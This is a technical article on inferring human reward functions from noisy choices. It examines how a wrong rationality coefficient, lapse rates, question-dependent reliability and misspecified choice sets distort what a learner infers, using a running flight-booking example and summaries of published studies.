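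Allowing β to be negative, for workers who deliberately give wrong answers, creates another ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every reward and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The comparisons alone therefore can't distinguish honest workers from saboteurs answering under the opposite rewards, so the learner has to assume that most workers are honest.

On real data, models with a β for each worker did only slightly better than plain Bradley-Terry. With 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces is older, the share of pairs in the right order rose from 79.01 to 79.21 percent. The organisers of that dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, which may have left little to gain. With 11,763 judgements about which passage is harder to read, the share rose from 68.04 to 69.59 percent, and an older model of worker reliability did slightly better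 than that. The advantage became large only when the team added simulated spammers to the face data, up to 44 percent of the workforce. Plain Bradley-Terry then deteriorated badly, while the models with a β for each worker held up much better.

### What a wrong value does to the inference

In the flight example, the effect of a wrong β depends on which answer the traveller gives and how many answers there are. The last column of the table covers the case where her true β is 1, her true red-eye penalty is 3, and she answers the original query afresh many times. The learner may choose any penalty that fits her answers.

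| Assumed β | Probability of r2 after the answer B | Odds in favour of r1 after the answer A | Penalty inferred from many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.578 | 1.3 to 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.860 | 3.3 to 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 149 to 1 | 2.2 |

Overestimating β makes the assistant trust a single mistaken answer too much. If r2 is right and her true β is 1, she answers A by mistake 27 percent of the time, and an assistant that assumes a β of 5 is then almost sure of the wrong reward. Underestimating β makes the assistant slow to learn. If it assumes 0.2, one answer of B raises the mean penalty only to 1.73 dollars, less than the 2 dollars that the red-eye saves. The assistant therefore books the red-eye she has just turned down, and it needs three answers of B to change the booking.

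The last column shows an error that more answers don't remove. The learner adjusts the gap until the gap times the assumed β fits the frequency of her answers. Assuming one fifth of the true β therefore makes the inferred gap five times too large, and assuming five times the true β makes it five times too small. A β that is 10 percent too low inflates the gap by only 11 percent. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves more generally that, under certain assumptions about how people behave, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person.

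*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found in simulations that assuming the true β doesn't always give the lowest measured regret. The respondent could either correct a robot or switch it off, and β described how well she chose between the two. The worst case was a learner that assumed careful choices from a respondent who chose at random. When the true β was higher, a wrong value affected the learner's beliefs much less, but the assumed value with the lowest regret was not the true one.

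One reason is that the simulation averaged regret over the posterior, as if the learner drew one reward function from it at random and optimised that function. Such a learner benefits from overconfidence. Suppose the traveller's true β is 1 and she answers B, so r2 is right with probability 0.860. An assistant that draws from the correct posterior books the flight she prefers 76 percent of the time (0.860² + 0.140²). One that wrongly assumes β = 5 almost always draws r2 and is right 86 percent of the time. An assistant that acts on the posterior mean, as in the earlier examples, books the daytime flight in both cases and gains nothing from the wrong value.

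### The calibration experiments of 2022

Ghosal and colleagues measured how much calibrating β helps, mostly with simulated respondents. Their task used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and a reward function gave each colour a value. The learner considered about 1,000 candidate reward functions, all with weight vectors of length 1. In the calibration phase, the respondent answered five questions for each of four known reward functions, and the learner fitted β to those 20 answers by maximum likelihood. The learner then asked five questions about an unknown reward function and acted on the posterior mean. The team measured regret on a scale where 0 means doing as well as a learner that knows the true reward and 1 means doing no better than a random policy.

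One study compared a fitted rationality coefficient β with a default of 1 and the true β, using three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, and stops, in which the respondent chooses when to halt a robot. When the respondent was very noisy, the default was too high, and the fitted value led to much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. When the default was too low, all three did about equally well.

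These respondents were Boltzmann-rational. The team next simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. A myopic respondent gives too little weight to later rewards, one with an extremal bias judges a trajectory by its most intense moment, and an optimist overrates the chance of good outcomes. For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret under myopia and extremal bias, though often by less than knowing the bias did. In a test that combined these two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases. Fitting β did not help with optimism. When myopic respondents gave comparisons, fitting β helped over a limited range of myopia, and when they gave stops, it made little difference.

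To find the reason, Ghosal and colleagues computed the best-fitting β with unlimited data. For a myopic respondent, it hardly changed with the reward function, so a value from calibration carried over to a new reward. It varied much more for an optimist. But when myopia was severe, the learner with the fitted β still did worse than the one that knew about the bias, even though the best-fitting β was stable and the softmax matched the behaviour closely. Every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could infer little about which one was right.

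*Human irrationality* (2021) had already found that assuming the wrong kind of error can make reward inference much worse. Its learner assumed a Boltzmann-rational respondent with β = 10, whatever the simulated person's real bias. The resulting loss was far larger than the differences between biases when the learner was given the correct one. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the only reward within her view, and the learner infers that the more distant reward can't be much better. A lower β would weaken this inference, but her behaviour would still provide no evidence in favour of the distant reward.

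A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, once to predict which question will be informative and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested these uses separately by giving the learner the true β values for one and a default for the other. In the first setting, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. The true values helped most when the learner used them to choose questions, because they led it to ask for the reliable comparisons. When it interpreted those comparisons with β = 1, it only underestimated how reliable they were.

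In the second setting, the true β values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. Even with the wrong values, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback. The damage came from interpreting them with a β ten times too high. When comparisons were the most reliable kind and the default again overestimated every β, the wrong values affected both the choice of queries and the interpretation of answers.

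The same work includes a study with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on screen. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult because the game ran at six steps a second and the player's marker kept sliding if she pressed nothing. For comparisons, she had unlimited time and saw a count of the steps spent on each colour. The team fitted β to each person's answers for four of the reward functions and tested the inference on the fifth. Each reward function was used as the test once per person, for a total of 35 trials.

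Fitting β lowered regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the learner chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. These p-values probably overstate the evidence because the test treated 35 pairs of results as independent, but the pairs came from seven people, and trials from the same person shared most of their calibration data.

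A larger problem is that calibration may not carry over to people's own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues admit that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. The participants could read the reward off the screen, so their errors were in steering and arithmetic. The assistant could likewise ask the traveller to pretend that a red-eye costs her exactly 3 dollars. Her mistakes would then show how well she subtracts, but a large part of her real difficulty may be that she doesn't know how much she minds a red-eye. A β estimated from the pretend questions would be too high for the real ones.

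### Whether to err on the low side

When no good estimate of β is available, Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating it. Further simulations with myopic demonstrations support this advice. Lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought its results close to those of the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made them much worse. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that when a respondent picks a worse option, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the flight example, the probability of mistakenly choosing A under r2 falls from 0.269 at β = 1 to 0.0067 at β = 5.

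One of their measures is less favourable. When the default underestimated β, regret stayed low but the error in the inferred weights rose. They explain that quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. That held in their grids, but it might not hold in a new environment with different trade-offs.

The theoretical case for a low β also relies on a faulty proof. Proposition 1 in their paper states that if the respondent never errs, her true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any β the learner assumes. The proof treats maximising the likelihood as equivalent to maximising exp(β r(c)), where c is the chosen option. It drops the normaliser, the sum over all the options in the denominator, which also depends on r. The full likelihood of a comparison rises with the reward gap between the chosen option and the rejected one, so a reward function that exaggerates this gap has a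 higher likelihood than the true one.

Suppose the traveller's true reward is r2, with a penalty of 3, and she never makes a mistake. She answers the original query ten times, always with B. Under r2 the gap is 1, so a learner with β = 1 gives each answer a probability of 0.731. A rival reward with a penalty of 6 has a gap of 4, which gives each answer a probability of 0.982. After ten answers the learner favours the rival by about 19 to 1. With β = 1, a gap of 1 implies two or three mistakes in ten answers, so the learner treats their absence as evidence of a larger penalty for red-eyes.

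The exaggeration affects bookings. If penalties of 3 and 6 dollars were equally likely at the start, the mean penalty is now 5.85 dollars, and the assistant will pay up to that much to avoid a red-eye, nearly twice what the traveller would pay. If the learner allows penalties of any size, it favours the largest ones over the true one by up to 396 to 1 at β = 0.2, 23 to 1 at β = 1, and 1.07 to 1 at β = 5.

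According to Proposition 2, the learner also becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, but the proof covers only the two extremes, zero and infinity. The claim holds for r1 against r2, which rank the flights differently, but fails for the penalties of 3 and 6, which rank them the same way. After one answer of B, the probability of the larger penalty is 0.5 at β = 0, rises to 0.573 at β = 1, and falls back to 0.502 at β = 5. Assuming a low β therefore makes the learner cautious about which option is better but can make it overconfident about how much better that option is.

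Setting β too low can even lead the learner to dismiss a correct answer. Suppose nine of the ten questions are the original query, and in the tenth the red-eye is 4 dollars cheaper than the daytime flight. The traveller, who never errs, takes the red-eye in the tenth because it saves more than her penalty of 3 dollars. Only this answer rules out a penalty of 6, but at β = 1 the learner treats it as a probable mistake and still favours 6 over 3, by 2.3 to 1.

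Underestimating β is reasonable protection when answers are few and noisy and the learner mainly needs to know which option is better. If the learner needs to know how much the respondent would pay to avoid a red-eye, varying the questions helps more. With five questions at a fare difference of 2 dollars and five at 4 dollars, all answered without error, a learner that assumes β = 1 favours the true penalty over a penalty of 6 by about 2,000 to 1.

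## Letting the noise depend on the question

The calculations so far used the same β for every question about flights. Even at a constant β, the traveller errs more often when the options are close in reward. This table shows how often she picks the worse of two flights.

| Reward gap | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 dollars | 49.5% | 47.5% | 37.8% |
| 1 dollar | 45.0% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
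| 3 dollars | 35.4% | 4.7% | 0.00003% |

Down each column, β stays the same and the error rate falls because the gap grows. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula accounts for this. Across each row, β changes while the gap stays the same, which could happen if one pair of fares is in dollars and another is in a currency the traveller has to convert. The ordinary formula doesn't account for changes in β, so if such changes are likely, the learner needs a model in which β depends on the question.

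### Answers given at random

The figure at the bottom right is hard to believe. At β = 5 the traveller would pick a flight that is 3 dollars worse about once in 3 million questions, but anyone can press the wrong button. A lapse rate λ allows for such slips. It is the share of answers she gives at random, whatever the reward gap:

$$P(B \mid r, \beta, \lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1-\lambda}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(B) - r(A)])}$$

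She picks the worse flight in half of her random answers, so with a lapse rate of 10 percent she errs at least 5 percent of the time, even when one flight is far better.

Suppose r2 is right, β is 5, and she mistakenly answers A in the original query. Without lapses, her answer favours r1 by 149 to 1. With a lapse rate λ of 10 percent, A has a probability of 0.950 under r1 and 0.056 under r2, so it favours r1 by only 17 to 1. However large β and the gaps are, one answer can't shift the odds by more than a factor of (2 − λ)/λ, which is 19 here.

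The limit applies to correct answers too. Suppose she considers the query afresh and answers B. Without lapses, B favours r2 by about 22,000 to 1, because under r1 she would waste 2 dollars by answering B, which she almost never does at β = 5. After both answers, the assistant favours r2 by 146 to 1. With lapses, B favours r2 by only 19 to 1, so the two answers nearly cancel and the assistant has to ask again.

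Leaving out lapses can also badly distort the estimate of β. Suppose the traveller answers 20 calibration questions about daytime flights that differ by 1 dollar and gets 18 right, which gives an estimate of 2.20. She then answers 20 more about flights that differ by 10 dollars and gets 19 right. Fitted to all 40 answers, β drops to 0.39, because under the softmax a 10-dollar mistake is extremely improbable unless β is low, and a low β implies frequent mistakes on the 1-dollar questions. The fitted model predicts that she will get 60 percent of those right, though she got 90 percent right. Fitting a lapse rate as well as β gives a lapse rate of 10 percent and a β of 2.83, which match both sets of answers exactly.

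Unlike the plain model, a model with lapses needs some calibration questions with a huge reward gap, because lapses cause nearly all the errors on those questions. If every calibration question has the same gap, a high lapse rate and a low β can explain the errors equally well.

### Complexity and attention

Economists call the same coefficient the scale of a logit model. Swait and Adamowicz, in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, pointed out that most empirical models assume consumers process all available information perfectly, and generally leave out how complex the choice is. Experiments in the 1990s had suggested that complexity changes how much people's choices vary, but not how much weight they give to each attribute. In the random-utility account, more variation means a lower β. If that finding holds,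 a learner can infer one reward function from both easy and hard questions, as long as it gives the hard ones less weight.

A common way to model this is to set β = exp(γ · x), where x lists features of the question or the person and γ holds their effects. For example, if needing to convert a currency is a yes-or-no feature with an effect of −0.7, it roughly halves β. The choice of features needs care because some measures of complexity include how close the options are in value, and closeness already produces more errors at a constant β.

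*Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives a reason why β would vary. Suppose a person can find out more about her options before she chooses, at a cost of κ per unit of information. She picks the strategy that gives her the highest expected payoff after subtracting that cost. The solution is again a softmax, with β equal to 1/κ, except that each option's exponential is multiplied by the overall probability that she chooses it. For two options this gives

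$$\ln \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \eta + \beta\,[r(B) - r(A)]$$

Here r is the reward she would assign after considering everything relevant, and η is her default, a tendency towards one option regardless of the facts. The derivation covers a person's choice in a given situation. The paper then uses the formula as a working model of comparison data in general, and lets η also include effects such as the order of the options.

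Doubling the cost of information halves β, which makes each answer much less informative. Suppose a learner must decide which of two flights is better when they differ by 1 dollar, with at most a 5 percent chance of error. Even if the learner knows β and there is no default, it needs at least 4 independent answers at β = 1 and at least 325 at β = 0.1, by the paper's lower bound.

### A β for each subject

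People may be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, made β a function of the two trajectories in the query:

$$\beta(\xi_1, \xi_2) = a \exp\left(-\left\lVert b\,\big([g(\xi_1), g(\xi_2)] - c\big)\right\rVert^2\right)$$

The function g turns each trajectory into a few numbers that describe it. The centre c marks the pair that the respondent judges most reliably, b sets how fast her reliability falls with distance from c, and a is the peak value, which is set to 1. If one respondent knows short flights and another knows long ones, both will be unreliable when they compare a short flight with a long one.

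They tested the model in two simulated control tasks with four simulated respondents. One version of the learner sent each query to a random respondent, and the other sent it to the respondent with the highest β for that query. Over five runs, the mean final reward for balancing a pole on a cart was 396 with random selection and 756 with selection by β. For making a simulated walker walk, it was 259 with random selection and 890 with selection by β. The gain is clear in the walking task, but the standard deviations in the pole task were above 330, so five runs are too few to be sure of the difference there.

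The experiment changed who answered but kept the learner's way of interpreting the answers the same. The learner also had to be given every respondent's β function. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this won't be possible with real people and leave estimating expertise to later work.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the smooth function with a table that holds one coefficient for each respondent on each topic. The coefficient takes the place of β in the Bradley-Terry formula.

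Earlier work on selecting respondents, including *The Expertise Problem*, has been described as keeping each person's β constant across contexts, but β varies across contexts in the 2022 formula. A table of β values by topic is easier to estimate than a function of every possible pair, because all the questions on a topic share one coefficient.

Their theory assumes that the learner knows the table. For an experiment on real data, they estimated the table from PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored the responses of language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They fitted the reward and the 308 coefficients together by maximum likelihood.

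To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group in the first topic. Fixing β for one group would have been enough, since all the groups share one reward function. Fixing it for all 14 also assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic. If one group is twice as reliable as another, the model cannot represent the difference, and the error can spread to the reward and the other coefficients.

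Once they had the table, Liu and colleagues let the learner choose which questions to use and which group should answer them, up to 5,000 answers. They then had the learned reward function pick the best of two to four responses to each question. Its picks had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for a learner that chose questions and groups at random. The difference was statistically significant but small. It's also unclear how much of it came from using a separate β for each topic, because no rival method chose questions and groups in the same way with a single β for each group.

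A separate simulation tested the effect of errors in the table. The true β values lay between 0 and 2, and the learner chose its questions and respondents using values that were too high by a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3. Performance stayed stable. However, the team describes these errors as affecting only those choices, so the test shows little about the harm from interpreting answers with the wrong β. It also didn't cover underestimates.

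### What a single β does to mixed questions

A learner that ignores such differences can get the ranking wrong even if most answers to every question are right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example in which three flights are worth 2, 1 and 0 dollars to a traveller, and her β depends on which two she is comparing.

| Comparison | Reward gap | β | Picks the better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
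| Best and middle | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Best and worst | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Middle and worst | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If each pair gets the same number of answers, a Bradley-Terry model with one β assigns rewards of about 0.98 to the best flight, 1.11 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. The middle flight ranks first because people choose it over the worst one so often. More answers in the same proportions would only make the learner more confident in this ranking.

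If one β applied to every pair, the log-odds for best over middle (0.4) and for middle over worst (2) would add up to the log-odds for best over worst. Their sum is 2.4, but the log-odds for best over worst are only 0.4. The paper proves that a single reward function can fit the log-odds exactly only if they add up in this way around every cycle of comparisons.

The same paper tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, it had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The best single set of scores left 4.2 percent of the log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5 percent expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the evidence for it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

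These votes came from real people, but limited attention isn't the only possible cause. They were pooled across many prompts and voters, and pooling alone can produce cycles, for example if voters disagree about what makes a good answer. The test can also miss differences in β, because data without any closed cycle of comparisons always pass it.

### Hard questions and near-ties

When a respondent's answers are split almost evenly, she may be nearly indifferent or she may have found the question hard. Suppose the traveller picks the daytime flight 55 percent of the time when it costs 1 dollar more than the red-eye. The log-odds are 0.2. If β is 1, the reward gap is 0.2 and the red-eye penalty is 1.2 dollars. If β is 0.1, perhaps because the website shows each fare in a different currency and each arrival in a different time zone, the gap is 2 and the penalty is 3 dollars.

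An assistant that makes this mistake, assuming a β of 1 and inferring a penalty of 1.2 dollars, will book the 6-dollar red-eye in the original query, although she would rather pay 8 dollars for the daytime flight. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* says the mistake is most worrying in questions about safety, where an important difference between two answers may be hard to notice. Treating an even split as indifference would then teach the learner that the difference doesn't matter.

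Repeating the question won't settle it, so the learner needs other evidence. It could show her two daytime flights in the same confusing format, with fares that differ by 2 dollars. If she picks the cheaper one only 55 percent of the time, her β for this format is 0.1. It could also show the original pair again in a clear format. If r2 is right and her β rises to 1, she will pick the daytime flight 88 percent of the time. A traveller who was nearly indifferent will still pick each flight about half the time.

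Varying the fares still works in principle, but it takes many answers when β = 0.1. With fare differences of 1 and 5 dollars, the learner needs about 800 answers at each to reduce the standard error of β to a quarter of β. Like the calibration questions, this method assumes that β depends on the format and not on the particular pair of flights.

Her response time might help too. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalysed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. Logistic curves fitted to each person's choices had slopes from 0.45 to 2.70, so β varied sixfold across people doing the same task.

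The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice carried 0.0001 bits. (A choice mostly shows which bar is closer, not by how much.)

That makes response time a useful extra signal, but the experiment doesn't show that it can separate hard questions from near-ties. It varied the size of the gap but didn't include bars that differed greatly in quality and were still hard to tell apart. People may be slow on those too, or they may give up quickly and guess. The task also had a correct answer, whereas someone deciding how much she minds a red-eye flight may take her time for other reasons.

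A hard question can also push people towards the wrong answer, which a low β can't describe. If the fares are clear but the overnight departure is easy to miss, the traveller will choose by price. With a fare difference of 1 dollar and a β of 1, she picks the red-eye 73 percent of the time, although she would prefer the daytime flight if she noticed. When the reward gap is 2 in favour of the daytime flight, no positive β can produce a majority for the red-eye. In the attention model, the default η has to account for the difference. Similarly, in the bar experiment, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

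### Using a language model to set β

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* takes its outside evidence from a language model. The model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the respondent's answer. The learner then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k\,(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β changes around it. On the larger of the two datasets in the study, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. β is then 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so the rule nearly amounts to keeping some answers and throwing out the rest.

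The study simulated human preferences instead of collecting them. It used about 29,000 test cases that invite cognitive biases, with three choices of the biased option for every choice of the correct one. The team trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to fine-tune a language model. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 1.8 percent after fine-tuning with β fixed at 1, and 67.6 percent after fine-tuning with β set by the judge. Setting β to other fixed values, or to random ones, gave results about as bad as fixing it at 1.

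The fixed values failed because most of the preferences were wrong, and changing β only changes how strongly the learner follows the majority. Letting β depend on the question alone doesn't help either, since the biased and correct choices on a question get the same β. In a test on the smaller dataset of 205 questions, setting β from the scenario alone gave 9.4 percent correct answers, about the same as the 9.9 percent with β fixed at 1. Setting β from the judge's view of the chosen response gave 54.6 percent.

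The successful version of β therefore depends on the answer, so the formula no longer defines a probability model. Suppose the gap is 1 in favour of flight B, and the judge's scores give β = 0.95 if the traveller picks B and 0.05 if she picks A. The formula then assigns B a probability of 0.721 and A a probability of 0.488, which add up to 1.21. The rule is better understood as a way of weighting the data. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule can't treat the result as the probability of her answer.

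The usefulness of the weights depends on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85 percent of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β fixed at 1. For the four kinds that it recognised less than 55 percent of the time, the share rose by at most 1 point. The team had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect and reverse judgements that were consistently wrong. These questions had correct answers that the judge could recognise, but there is no such answer to whether the traveller minds red-eye flights. A judge that rates 3 dollars as too much to pay for a night's sleep would discard her honest answers.

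### Respondents who are still learning

Reliability can also change with time, because people learn what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, a purely theoretical paper, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who watches such a person's actions rather than asking her questions. They keep β constant and let the person's estimate of her reward change. At each step she chooses by the usual softmax, with her current estimate in place of her true reward. They assume that her total error up to time T grows more slowly than T, so her average error goes to zero.

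The observer's method is to count how often she has chosen each option and find the reward function that would produce those frequencies at the known β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error grows like √T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error also goes to zero. The guarantee applies once she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak if she chooses some option very rarely.

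For example, suppose the traveller has the same choice between flights A and B on every trip. On her first ten trips she thinks red-eyes won't bother her, so she chooses as if the penalty were zero. After that, she knows the penalty is 3 dollars. If her choices match the model's probabilities at β = 1, an assistant that counts all her bookings equally will infer a penalty of 1.70 dollars after 20 trips and 2.71 after 100.

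Giving the early bookings a lower β would reduce their influence, but it would describe them incorrectly. Her choices were as noisy as usual, but she based them on a mistaken idea of what she likes. Ignoring the first ten bookings would avoid the error altogether, but the assistant would need a way to determine when she had finished learning.

The result also depends on her continuing to make softmax errors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer that knows only that her average loss goes to zero. She might book flight B every time. The observer then learns that B is at least as good as A, but it can't tell whether she would pay an extra 1 dollar or 100 dollars to avoid a red-eye. They prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the size of her preferences in this case, however long the observer watches.

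## Specifying what the person was choosing among

A learner with the right β and the right candidate rewards can still misinterpret an answer if it is mistaken about which options the respondent had. The softmax numerator depends only on the option she picked, but the denominator sums over every option she could have picked, so a mistake in the choice set changes the likelihood the learner assigns to her answer under each candidate reward.

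Suppose the traveller is offered only flights A and B and picks B, but the assistant believes she also turned down flight D, a daytime flight with another airline for $6.50. The assistant is comparing r2 with r3, which is r2 plus 3 for flying with B's airline. It starts with even odds between the two, and β is 1.

| Assumed choice set | P(B) under r2 | P(B) under r3 | Probability of r3 after the answer B |
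|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 0.982 | 0.57 |
| A, B and D | 0.171 | 0.806 | 0.82 |

If r2 were right, she would probably have taken D, so the assistant concludes that she likes B's airline. Acting on the posterior mean, it will pay up to $2.47 extra to fly her with that airline. With the correct choice set, it would pay at most $1.72 extra.

Repeating the query makes this worse. Suppose r2 is right and she answers the query ten times independently, choosing B seven times and A three times, about the split that β = 1 predicts. With the correct choice set, the assistant favours r2 by about 420 to 1, but if it keeps assuming that she turned down D, it favours r3 by about 670 to 1.

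A little algebra gives the general effect of adding an option o to the assumed set C:

$$P(c \mid r, C \cup \{o\}) = P(c \mid r, C)\,\left[1 - P(o \mid r, C \cup \{o\})\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the probability that she would not have chosen o. Including an option by mistake therefore lowers the likelihood most for the candidates under which she would have been most likely to choose it. Under r2 she would have chosen D 77 percent of the time, so r2 loses 77 percent of its likelihood, while r3 loses 18 percent.

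### Why an explicit question doesn't settle the choice set

An assistant that writes its own question knows which flights it displayed, but not which ones she considered. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) describes how consumers often simplify a complex decision by first narrowing the options to a consideration set, the few they evaluate seriously. If D was at the bottom of the screen and she never scrolled that far, her choice set was A and B, even though the assistant also displayed D.

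When the question has only two options and she overlooks one, she picks the other whatever her reward is. If she is equally likely to overlook either, these answers are random, and the lapse rate already accounts for them. If she always overlooks the same one, her answers lean towards the other, and a lapse rate that splits lapses evenly between the options doesn't fit. With three options, neither a lapse rate nor a lower β describes what happens when she overlooks D, because her choice between A and B still depends on her reward.

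She may also compare an option with something the assistant didn't show. This doesn't matter in an either-or question if she follows the softmax, because by Luce's axiom the odds of B over A don't depend on what else she has in mind. But suppose the assistant asks a yes-or-no question, "Shall I book B?", and she says yes because she is comparing B with a 10-dollar daytime flight on another website. Like a booking made from a screen of daytime flights, her yes carries no information about red-eyes, but an assistant that assumes the alternative was A will still treat it as evidence for r2.

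### Five kinds of mistake

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) begins with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes she saw both, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They classify such mistakes by how the assumed set differs from the real one and by whether the respondent had the best option, meaning the one with the highest true reward across both sets. They tested each class in 24 simulated cases.

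| Class | The learner's assumed set | Did the respondent have the best option? | Learner's typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she didn't have | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she didn't have | No | Too low | 0.228 |
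| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | No | Varied widely | 2.059 |

There is no B1 because a learner whose only error is leaving options out can't include one the person lacked. Freedman and colleagues also excluded cases in which the person picks something outside the assumed set, since such an "impossible" answer would alert the learner to its mistake.

The simulations used four grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, with lava of varying intensity and a goal in one corner. The reward combined the lava, the goal and a penalty for each time step. The learner was given the weight on the goal and inferred the other two weights from one demonstration. The team listed every demonstration that would be best under at least one candidate reward, then drew the respondent's set and the learner's set from that list at random, six pairs for each class in each grid world. The simulated respondent always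 gave the best demonstration in her set, while the learner interpreted it with a softmax and acted on the posterior mean.

Regret here is relative to a learner that knew the true choice set, not one that knew the true reward. It can therefore be negative when the wrong choice set happens to push the learner towards the right reward. Confidence is based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a probability distribution, and is relative to the same learner.

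The median regret was zero in every class, so the mistake often did not make the learner's behaviour worse. The mean for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half of the class's total, and without it the mean would be about 1.1. The mean of 0.228 for B2 is hard to distinguish from zero, because the standard deviation is 0.64 and there are only 24 cases.

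Freedman and colleagues also tested a mismatch with a more realistic cause. In a fifth grid world, the simulated respondent considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The learner treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the respondent was also considering a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The respondent chose a long route through some lava. The learner inferred badly wrong weights, with a regret of 0.666, although it was less confident than it would have been with the true set of routes.

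### When a wrong choice set costs nothing on average

The results for A1 and A2 are exact mirror images. If you swap the respondent's set and the learner's set in an A1 case, you get an A2 case with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues turn this into a theorem that the expected regret is zero under these assumptions:

- Each pair of choice sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped.
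- The respondent picks the best option in her set and would pick the same one from either set.
- The learner uses the same β with both sets and maximises expected reward under its posterior.

The proof only requires swapping the roles of the two sets. Her answer is the same either way, so the learner's loss from using the second set in place of the first equals its gain when the roles are reversed. Both arrangements are equally likely, so the average is zero.

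This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem allows large losses in particular cases as long as equal gains elsewhere offset them. Those gains are possible partly because even the learner with the true choice set wrongly assigns some probability to errors by a respondent who never makes any. If its model of her were entirely correct, no other assumptions could do better on average over the prior. The symmetry is also unlikely in practice. An assistant that displays a list of flights will often include some that the traveller missed, but will seldom leave out one that she saw.

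### How an answer can teach the opposite of the truth

The disasters in B3 happen when the respondent's answer is the worst option, under the true reward, in the set the learner assumes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, reversing the sign of every weight reverses the ranking of the options. The answer is then the best option under the reversed reward, so it supports that reward more than the true one.

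For example, suppose r2 is right and the traveller had only two flights to choose from, the 6-dollar red-eye A and a 10-dollar daytime flight. Their rewards are −9 and −10, so she takes A. The assistant wrongly believes that the daytime flight cost 5 dollars, so she seems to have paid an extra dollar to fly overnight. The assistant compares r2 with its opposite, the reward of someone who enjoys both spending money and flying overnight. The probability of r2 falls from 0.5 to 0.018, whereas it would have risen to 0.731 if the assistant had used the true choice set.

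If the assistant had added the 5-dollar flight but kept the 10-dollar one in its assumed set, the mistake would belong to B2. Someone who enjoys spending money would have taken the 10-dollar flight, so her choice of A is now evidence against the opposite reward too. The probability of r2 is then 0.063, which is still bad. Freedman and colleagues point out that in B2 the assumed set always includes something worse than her answer if she had more than one option. The peanut shopper had only one, so a B2 mistake led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted.

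Based on these results, they suggest erring towards a large assumed set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But they overlook the risk, under their own classification, that an extra option might be one the respondent lacked and would have preferred, which turns a harmless A2 mistake into a B2 mistake. The assistant made this B2 mistake with flight D.

### The argument for assuming a small set

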